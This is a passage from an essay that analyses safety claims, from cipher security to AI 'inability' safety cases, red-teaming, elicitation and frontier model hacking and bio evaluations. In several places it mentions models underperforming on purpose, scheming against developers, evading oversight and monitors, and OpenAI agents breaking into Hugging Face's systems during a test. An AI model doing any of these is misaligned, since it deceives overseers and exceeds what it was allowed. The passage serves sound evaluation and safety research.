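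Repeated attempts change the estimate only if they make up a different share of past effort than of future effort. If nine-tenths of both merely repeats earlier failures, E and e each shrink by a factor of ten and their ratio stays the same. But a hundred copies of an AI model that all try the same ideas might add only ten years' worth of useful effort in a year, rather than a hundred, which raises the cipher's chance of survival from 17% to 67%. If instead twenty years of human attempts were so alike that they were worth only five, the cipher would have a 5% chance of surviving a hundred years' worth of new ideas.

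The formula also ignores partial progress. It always gives a real chance of success in the next minute, but Cotton-Barratt points out that people working on fusion can see that another $100 won't solve the problem today. Cryptographers also know more than a cipher's age, such as that the best attacks on AES-128 reach only seven of its ten rounds. Ord warns that the argument from ignorance is fragile because any further information about a thing changes the distribution.

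In Ord's terms, the Lindy effect disappears when the rate of failure has a floor above zero. Suppose a company relies on keeping a method secret, and each year there is a 1% chance that an employee leaks it. The yearly risk of losing the secret can't fall below 1%, however long the secret has lasted, but the formula's estimate of about 1/t after t years would fall below 1% after a century.

### Judged frequency

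A rare failure will happen more often as use grows, even if the failure rate per use stays the same. If a product fails once in a million uses, it will probably not fail in a thousand uses, but the expected number of failures in a billion uses is 10^-6 × 10^9 = 1,000. The claim "this won't happen" stops being true somewhere around the first million uses.

A flight program that fails on average once in 10^9 hours has about a 10% chance of failing within 100 million hours. If airlines fly it for ten times as long, that chance rises to about 63%, even though the program is as reliable as before.

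The rate can also change because conditions change. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to use measurements of a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. They also mentioned that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. That earlier record was for slightly different software. A recent update contained a fault that let one recovering switch disrupt its neighbors, which crippled AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

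### How the grounds fail

| Ground | Warning signs | Speed of failure | Can defenders recover? | Do claims fail together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law or proof | None unless somebody checks the premises | Immediate, and often unnoticed | Yes, for future use, by restoring the premise | Only if they share the false premise |
| Cost, with a fixed attack | Falling prices, visible for years | Gradual | Yes, for new data, with longer keys | Yes, cheaper computing affects every system |
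| No known technique | Partial attacks, or none | Possibly overnight | Only by changing the system | Often only one scheme and its relatives |
| Judged frequency | Near misses, growing use, changed conditions | Gradual or sudden | Often, by limiting use or restoring conditions | Yes, if copies share a fault |

A new technique sometimes gives users years of warning. Twelve years passed between Wang's attack on SHA-1 and the first published collision, so users had time to switch to another hash function. Users of SIKE would have had no such warning, because the first serious attack recovered keys within an hour.

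The public timetable can also be misleading. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's competition about 17 hours after the attack became public, but Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, the month before. Keeping methods secret, as with the December findings, may delay attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether a partial attack is close to becoming practical.

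Lenstra observed that cheaper computing weakens all systems alike, whereas a new method usually weakens one kind. For example, an advance in factoring doesn't help break AES. This is less reassuring now that one AI system can look for attacks on many schemes. Besides the attacks on HAWK, AES and LEA, Anthropic's project produced a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent-128, and slightly improved attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. These schemes don't all use the same mathematics, but confidence in all of them rested partly on human experts' failure to find better attacks.

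Recovery is hardest for stored data. The owner of a stolen encrypted file can switch to a better cipher, but the thief's copy will still be encrypted with the old one. Lenstra concluded that nobody can fully guarantee long-term protection of such data, because a disastrous discovery is always possible.

### Claims with several premises

A claim that depends on several premises fails as soon as one of them does. Under the cost model, a 20-bit margin lasts 30 years if nobody finds a much better attack. If people have already searched for 20 years without finding one, the chance that they find none in the next 30 at the same pace is 20/50, or 40%. At 100 times that pace, the chance of failure reaches 50% in 73 days, so the 30-year limit set by falling prices hardly matters.

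Suppose the owner of the encrypted laptop wants the file to stay secret for ten years and estimates four chances:

| Premise | Ground | Chance it holds for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key is random and secret | Premise of a proof | 99% |
| No attacker can afford to try every key | Cost | Almost 100% |
| Nobody finds a practical shortcut | No known technique | 67% |
| The thief doesn't guess the code | Judged frequency | 99% |

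The chance that all four premises hold is at most 67%, the chance that the least likely one holds. It is at least about 65%, because the premises' chances of failure add up to at most 35%. Both bounds hold even if the premises tend to fail together. Doubling the key length would strengthen only the second premise, which is already nearly certain, so it would barely change the overall chance.

The weakest premise sets only an upper limit on the chance that all the premises hold. If ten independent premises are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that they all do is about 60%, even though none looks doubtful on its own.

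A file is safer when an attacker has to defeat several protections. If the owner encrypts it with two unrelated schemes, one inside the other, and each has a 67% chance of lasting ten years, the chance that at least one lasts is 89%. This figure assumes that the schemes fail independently, but separately written versions of a program tend not to. Similarly, a single advance in AI could expose flaws in both schemes.

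Real claims nearly always mix several grounds, so the four kinds are useful for sorting a claim's separate premises, not whole claims. Even a single premise can change from "nobody knows how" to "few can pay", as may have happened with P-256, but sorting the premises still tells the owner what to watch. Watching chip prices won't warn the owner of a new theorem, and checking even an excellent proof won't reveal who has copied the key. Where one premise is much weaker than the rest, as in the laptop example, the owner can ignore fine distinctions among the others and work on that one.

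### Responses matched to grounds

When a claim rests on a law or proof, it is useful to recheck the premises, especially after somebody changes the system. More time without an incident adds little evidence that the claim still holds, since a duplicated one-time pad can go unnoticed for years.

A claim of computational infeasibility needs more margin. At Lenstra's rate, ten extra bits last 15 years. They barely slow ciphers like AES, but public-key systems become noticeably slower as keys grow. Extra margin can also offset a modest improvement in the attack.

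The owner of a system should also subtract the time needed to act. If a margin will last 30 years, the data must stay secret for 20, and replacing the system takes five, the replacement has to start within five years. Data encrypted on the last day before the change still needs 20 years of protection.

Anyone relying on a claim that no method is known needs a replacement that is ready and works differently. Lenstra noted that designers can often modify or retire a weakened cipher or hash function because there are plenty of others, but public-key systems have few alternatives. Switching takes time even when an alternative exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, but still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

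Defenders can also increase E by hiring people or running AI systems to attack a design before anyone depends on it. In the example with 20 years of past effort, a year of testing at 100 times the past pace would have an 83% chance of finding an attack. Finding it then would do much less harm than finding it after people depend on the design. In their joint statement, the two companies describe this kind of testing as normal practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

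An expiry date for such a claim should depend on effort. To keep a 90% chance of survival under the simple formula, an organization has to review the claim whenever total effort has grown by one-ninth. After 20 years of steady work, that growth takes a little over two years at the old pace and eight days at 100 times that pace, so a yearly review would be more than enough at the old pace but far too infrequent at the faster one.

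A frequency claim should expire after a certain amount of use. If the failure rate is one in a million and the owner will accept a 10% chance of at least one failure, the claim should expire after about 100,000 uses. After that, the owner needs a lower rate, a limit on use, or a decision to accept more risk. If conditions change, the owner should run new tests, using the 3/n rule to work out how many failure-free trials are needed.

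Finding and fixing faults can lower the failure rate, but progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command and control program that engineers repaired each time it failed in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected the view, which others had attributed to them, that there is one fixed limit to the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes with technology and experience.

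## Which grounds an AI inability argument uses

When AI developers release a model, they often argue that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if someone wants to use it for that. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave this inability argument its standard form and compared it with the alternatives. If someone asks why a robber won't steal a diamond, one could answer that the robber is in jail, that this robber doesn't steal, or that the robber is an infant. The inability argument is like the third answer. It doesn't depend on restraints or good intentions, so it is meant to hold even if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and alter.

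An infant, like Lewis's ape, lacks the body for the task. Developers can rarely identify such a definite cause in a model, so they infer from tests that it cannot do a task.

### The standard argument

Clymer and colleagues give the argument six premises:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, has found the ways in which users or the model could cause the catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes for the dangerous work, and a model that fails them can't carry out any of those plans.
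3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model stays unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real users, and the model itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

Suppose the catastrophe is a biological attack by terrorists who ask a chatbot for detailed instructions. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the red team writes questions about bioweapon development and sets a pass mark of 50%. It fine-tunes the model on correct answers to some of the questions and tests it on the rest. If the model still scores below 50%, the developer concludes that it couldn't give the terrorists usable instructions.

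The developer could be wrong at any step. The terrorists might need help with laboratory technique, which a written test doesn't measure. Fine-tuning can miss an ability if the human examples don't show the way the model would do the task, if there are too few examples, or if the training goes wrong. A model might also underperform on purpose.

Clymer and colleagues' main remedy is a margin of safety, in which the red team also tests the model on easier versions of each task. If the model fails those too, a moderate improvement in how people use it is unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues rated the inability argument as strong and ready to use in 2024, but expected it to stop working as models improved. For example, a system that could do half of a large economy's mental work could probably also earn enough money online to support itself, which is one of the abilities being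 tested.

### A template for cyberattacks

Later in 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out the inability argument for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They divide this risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no security training uses a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers need to test only the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

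The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade them by checking whether the solver has the string. The pass mark comes from testing people. If the non-expert and the model together do as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity, the developer can no longer claim that the model is unable to help.

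Goemans and colleagues also list ways each claim could be false. Governments may keep attack methods secret. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. A state might have a private database of software flaws and fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluators have. The template also depends on several lists being complete. For example, the evaluators must have thought of every kind of reason a model might score below its true ability, which is "left as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

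### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Later versions of the argument are often indirect. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct evidence that a model fails to manipulate people, which requires human volunteers, from indirect evidence that it lacks a skill needed for manipulation, such as planning or understanding what other people think.

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued indirectly that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. The company claimed that a model could do this only if it understood its own situation and could evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Six outside reviewers spent three months on this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues,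 2026) reports that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

A follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), rebuilt DeepMind's case around safeguards. It lists the remaining objections and notes that many "would be fatal for an inability argument alone". One is that the human scores were so noisy that the comparison between Gemini and people reversed on two of the five tasks. The paper says there is a strong case for removing the inability branch.

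In November 2025, METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, made a broader argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This model's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. METR then extended the trend in OpenAI's models by six months, using the pessimistic end of the range, and got 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a model that succeeds half the time on 20-hour tasks would be too weak to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on the internet without human help.

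### Sorting the premises

The table shows which of the four grounds each part of the argument rests on. Two parts rest on a pair of grounds.

| Part of the argument | Ground | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list of ways to cause harm is complete | No known technique | Methods the red team missed, or that others keep secret |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't cause the harm | No known technique | Routes to harm that don't need the tested skill |
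| The testers brought out the model's full ability | No known technique | Better ways of using the same model |
| The model had no successes in n runs | Judged frequency | Success rates too low to show up in n runs |
| Users have limited tokens, tools and extra training | Cost | Users who spend more than the testers did |
| The model stays unable while in use | Cost and no known technique | Later training and later discoveries |
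| The red team matches real attackers | Cost and no known technique | Attackers with more money or knowledge |

### What the testers know

A list of ways to cause harm is a claim about what a certain group, K, knew at a certain time, t. In the cyber template, K consists of published researchers and the experts the developer consulted. Before 1990, academic cryptographers could have carefully listed attacks on ciphers and still left out differential cryptanalysis, because IBM and the NSA were keeping it secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies, which would add to K some of the people who know secret methods.

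Choosing proxy tasks involves the same kind of claim. In practice, DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth means that DeepMind knew of no way to cause severe harm without it. Barrett and colleagues looked for one and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to hide the update, because it went through a trusted channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. Their other example, a software error that lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

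In other cases, the proxy test is easier to run than to interpret. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but testers can check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. An inability argument based on the exam still has to show that a person who can't pass it can't build the weapon.

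*Elicitation* means bringing out what a model can do, using prompts, fine-tuning and *scaffolding*, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. Goemans and colleagues would ideally have testers continue until there are "no known approaches" that would predictably improve the results much. This is a sensible place to stop, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the testers know. METR tried to add to that knowledge by asking OpenAI for assurances, including that it had shared every technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. It had introduced a similar checklist for GPT-5 a few months earlier, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence in the results.

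Testers may also fail to bring out an ability because they show the model how a human would do the task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a set of AI research problems on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model fine-tuned to copy the experts might do worse than one left to work in its own way. Sometimes testers only have to tell the model to keep going. Claude, for example, dismissed AES as too well studied to attack until a researcher told it to continue.

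### Budgets without a price

In an AI inability argument, the testers know their budget, B, but usually not the resources needed for success, C, because the model failed at every budget they tried. Without C, nobody can calculate a margin in bits, as cryptographers can for a cipher. The testers know only that success would take more than they used, if it is possible at all.

Evaluators can check whether a larger token budget helps. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence that doubling the budget with the same setup wouldn't help much, but weaker evidence about a user with better scaffolding, who might make use of tokens that METR's setup wasted. METR tried two other setups, and both seemed to do worse.

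*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an illustrative sketch that states its budgets more openly than most safety arguments do. The sketch describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its safety case allows for a year's expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for extra training with about 10^25 operations, just over a tenth of the original computation. Once either allowance is used up, the developer has to write a new safety case. When the safety case expires therefore depends partly on effort, as it should for a claim that no method is known.

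A red team's budget also determines which attackers the argument covers. Redwood Research imagines a red team of a hundred full-time contractors. This team would be larger than the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably more skilled, so its failure would be evidence that they would fail too. It would be much weaker evidence about an intelligence agency. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that outsiders can't measure the gap between the red team and such an agency, because the agency's capabilities are classified.

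### No successes in n runs

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Testers who run it 100 times have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no success, even though a user who runs it 500 times has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | No success in 100 test runs | At least one success in 500 attempts |
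| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 5% |

By the 3/n rule, 100 clean runs show only that the success rate is probably below 3%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 14,000 clean runs, or 28 times the number of attempts. The ratio is about the same for 50 attempts or 5,000.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failures set them back little and they can easily tell which attempt worked. Hacking often meets both conditions, since an attacker can try each program on a practice machine, but biology rarely does, because somebody would have to test 500 sets of instructions in a laboratory. Seeing no successes in 100 runs is therefore less reassuring about cyberattacks than about bioweapons, even at the same underlying success rate. The same caution applies to METR's 50%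 figure. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. METR's argument about survival on the internet partly avoids this problem, because a model hiding from the police can't fail nine times without being caught.

These calculations assume independent runs, which real tests seldom provide. A hundred runs may consist of 25 attempts at each of four tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

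effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the hundred runs are worth about 29. A model with a 1% success rate would get through 29 independent runs without a success 75% of the time. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt as a run. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt to draw out the ability, not a hundred.

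A clean result also depends on the skill of the testers, as it did for the locksmiths who tried Bramah's lock. As a positive control, Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the testers find the ability in 90% of campaigns against this control, and mistakenly report it in 10% of campaigns against a model that lacks it. A campaign that finds nothing in a new model then reduces the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine. If they mistakenly reported it in 85% of those campaigns instead, the factor would be only 1.5. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

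Some well-known negative findings come from too few runs to support the conclusions people draw from them. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats "this model can't do it" as a statistical hypothesis. The developer picks a rate p₀ low enough to be safe, and the test has to show that the model's true success rate is below p₀. The paper applies this approach to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited ones lacked statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a policy needs a rate below 1 in 1,000, 100 runs can't establish it even if the model fails every time, because a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail all 100 runs 90% of the time.

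Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a test that checks the evidence after each run and stops as soon as there is enough, which saves up to 40% of the runs on average when the ability is absent. Testing many abilities requires more runs for each one. With a 5% error rate for each of ten abilities, a model that had all ten at the threshold rate would have a 40% chance of being wrongly declared to lack at least one. Bonferroni's correction, one of the two methods the paper adapts, divides the permitted error among the ten. For a threshold of 1%, each ability then needs 528 clean runs instead of 299.

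No amount of this kind of testing could show that some of the proposed risk targets are met. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets the acceptable risk at less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer who was 95% sure that the whole inability argument was sound would still see a 5% chance that it was unsound. To meet the target, the yearly chance of such an event in that case would have to be below 2 in a million, and the tests provide no evidence about that number. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical target because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for AI.

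### What rests on law or proof

Almost nothing in an inability argument rests on a law of nature or a proof. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a rare exception, which it calls trivial. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can't process audio because it accepts only text. Anyone who knows its design can tell this without running a test. This limit applies only to the model by itself, since a user can connect it to a program that turns speech into text.

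One claim in the cyber template, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is certain because it is true by definition. It therefore gives the developer no information about novel attacks, and the capture-the-flag exercises cover only conventional ones. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for them after release and being ready to withdraw the model.

Developers can still word a claim as if a proof supported it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This covers every possible method, as Shannon's theorem does. But the sample continues with the claim that safety training makes the system refuse forbidden requests in the scenarios tested. A system that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and the tested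 scenarios are a small part of the ways it could be modified or used. Taken literally, the "regardless" claim would even cover using the system as the starting point for training a much stronger one. A limit on extra training, such as the tenth in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, separates modifying a model from building a new one.

### One model and AI in general

"This model cannot" and "AI cannot" are different claims that people easily confuse. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same after release unless somebody trains it further. If Gemini 2.5 Pro can't plan a certain attack, another company's release of a stronger model doesn't change that, but it could immediately make "AI can't plan this attack" false.

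A developer who wants to extend an inability argument to future models needs an extra premise. METR assumed that the trend would continue, and acknowledged that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could break it. Google DeepMind sets alert levels for its tests and assumes that if one model stays below them, so will any model it develops before the next round of testing. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind is trying to create some of the abilities that would defeat its argument, because a model that understands its situation makes a better product. This problem doesn't arise for a cipher, because its owner isn't trying to make it easier to break.

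Even the narrower claim depends on more than the weights. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that Project Naptime, which gave the same model new scaffolding, raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. The testers who got 5% had measured the model together with their own way of using it. A released model stays the same while people keep looking for better ways to use it, much as they keep looking for better attacks on a published cipher.

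As with the stolen file, it matters who holds the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and try each new technique on it for years. Redwood Research points out that no red team can substitute for the whole research community over such a period. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, so each round of tests has to be right only until the next one.

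### Can tests set an upper limit?

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the cyber template, thinks that inability arguments work well for weak enough models. According to its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument, so it is better to write it down. Confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold for danger, because a small error in the tests, the elicitation or the threshold itself hardly matters when a model is far below the threshold but could reverse the conclusion when it is close.

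Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that tests can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure proves little, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out all of the model's abilities. The two also argue that a model that can do only parts of a dangerous task might pick up the rest from information in its prompt. They accept that tests could in principle measure the risk of misuse by people, provided the testers are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. But they see no such standard for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

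Barnett and Thiergart are right if an upper limit has to hold against every possible method, but by that standard nobody has shown that RSA is secure either. People rely on RSA because capable attackers have worked on it for decades and published what they found. A new model has only the tests its developer arranged before release. The real disagreement with the AI Security Institute is therefore about how much an undiscovered technique could improve a model's results.

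The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that new scaffolding could add a lot, at least when testers use a score to judge how close a model is to being dangerous. A score of 5% looks far below a threshold of 50%, but new scaffolding took the model past 50% without changing its weights. Clymer and colleagues' method of setting easier tasks gives a better measure. If a model can't exploit even the simplest flaws when testers point them out, new scaffolding has less ability to build on. The Institute's position is reasonable for such models, particularly if the likely attackers are amateurs. It gives little support to developers whose models can already do most of the component tasks.

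METR still tests what new models can do, but its risk assessments no longer center on inability. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR considers whether a developer's AI agents have misbehaved, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much they are speeding up the developer's research. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR called regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

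Developers who rely on safeguards rather than inability still need many of the same premises. To show that nobody can get past a monitoring system, a red team has to list the ways of evading it, try them within some budget and fail. Clymer and colleagues structure this argument the same way as the inability argument.

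## How AI inability claims have fared and whether they can rest on firmer ground

OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for both cyberattacks and biological weapons in its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a published report on the model's abilities and risks. The cyber rating came from 172 capture-the-flag tasks, the practice break-ins used in the cyber template. OpenAI found that, with ten attempts at each task, GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school-level tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 1% of the professional-level tasks. It concluded that the model "does not advance real world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" enough to count as a medium risk.

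### Hacking, 2024 to 2026

Scores on such tests rose quickly. By December 2024, OpenAI had reported that its model o1 solved 46%, 13% and 13% of the tasks at the three levels, given 12 attempts at each task. On another set of tasks, meant for experts, no model succeeded before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

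OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, now has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, at every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

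The wording then changed twice within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level. A vice president of research told reporters that Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

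"Cannot rule out" means that the inability claim has lost its support, though nobody has shown that the model has the ability. OpenAI acted on this weaker statement when it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It didn't wait 25 days for the stronger statement that the model had the ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorized the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

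Experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and told it to break into both. They supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra, which could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers, produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some standard protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which Astra produced in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

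The security firm Irregular got a less alarming result from the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only Irregular's results could have written a truthful inability claim about such targets. OpenAI's experts had tried other targets with a different setup, including web access, which Irregular's tests didn't allow. The published accounts don't establish whether the setup or the targets explain the different results.

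Models rated below Critical could still do harm. Before August, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated every model before Astra High at most.

### Biology, from "does not" to "can't rule it out"

Anthropic's claims about biological risks changed in the same way, but earlier. In February 2025 the company released Claude Sonnet 3.7 after determining that it didn't need the safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which protect against a model helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that, because of rising test scores, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific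 education develop such weapons.

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards whenever the company hadn't shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. A failed inability argument was therefore enough to require them, even without evidence of danger. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

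OpenAI's biology rating for Astra works similarly. The company treats Astra as High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It tests this with four sets of questions about laboratory work. Because Astra refuses to answer many of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Questions about | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
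| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems in virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten, hands-on knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on the hands-on questions only if its refusals are counted as correct answers. Counting them this way is right for a test meant to support a "cannot" claim, since a refusal isn't evidence of ignorance. But a model trained to refuse everything would then score 100%, so the adjusted score is only an upper estimate.

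None of this proves the older claims wrong. GPT-4o may really have been unable to help much with a cyberattack, and Sonnet 3.7 with a weapon. Few people have reason to retest GPT-4o with 2026 methods, so the lack of a refutation doesn't confirm its rating.

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted a researcher's forecast that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The forecast was about right for the lower thresholds, but developers have since made the same argument about higher ones. OpenAI no longer argues that its best model can't help a novice with a known pathogen, only that it can't help an expert create a new one.

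### Tests that models still fail

The argument at this higher level has held so far. Astra scored below OpenAI's Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests of biological design. The table gives the better of two scores for each test, one from the standard model and one from a version without refusal training.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict how well altered virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
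| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

A new generation of model brought no progress on the first task and little on the third, while hacking scores jumped. Low scores on these tasks are some evidence of a real gap, since the data were mostly unpublished and the model couldn't have memorized them. The thresholds have much weaker support. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also describes all its test results as a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to test-based upper limits therefore applies here too.

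Astra also stayed below High in *AI self-improvement*, the ability to speed up AI research, although it scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* noted that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test. AISI tests whole attacks on practice networks that no defenders are watching, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a guarded company.

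### New model, better setup or more tokens

A higher score can come from new weights, a better way of using the old weights, or more compute at run time. New weights don't affect a claim about the older model, but the other two can show that the claim was wrong when the developer made it.

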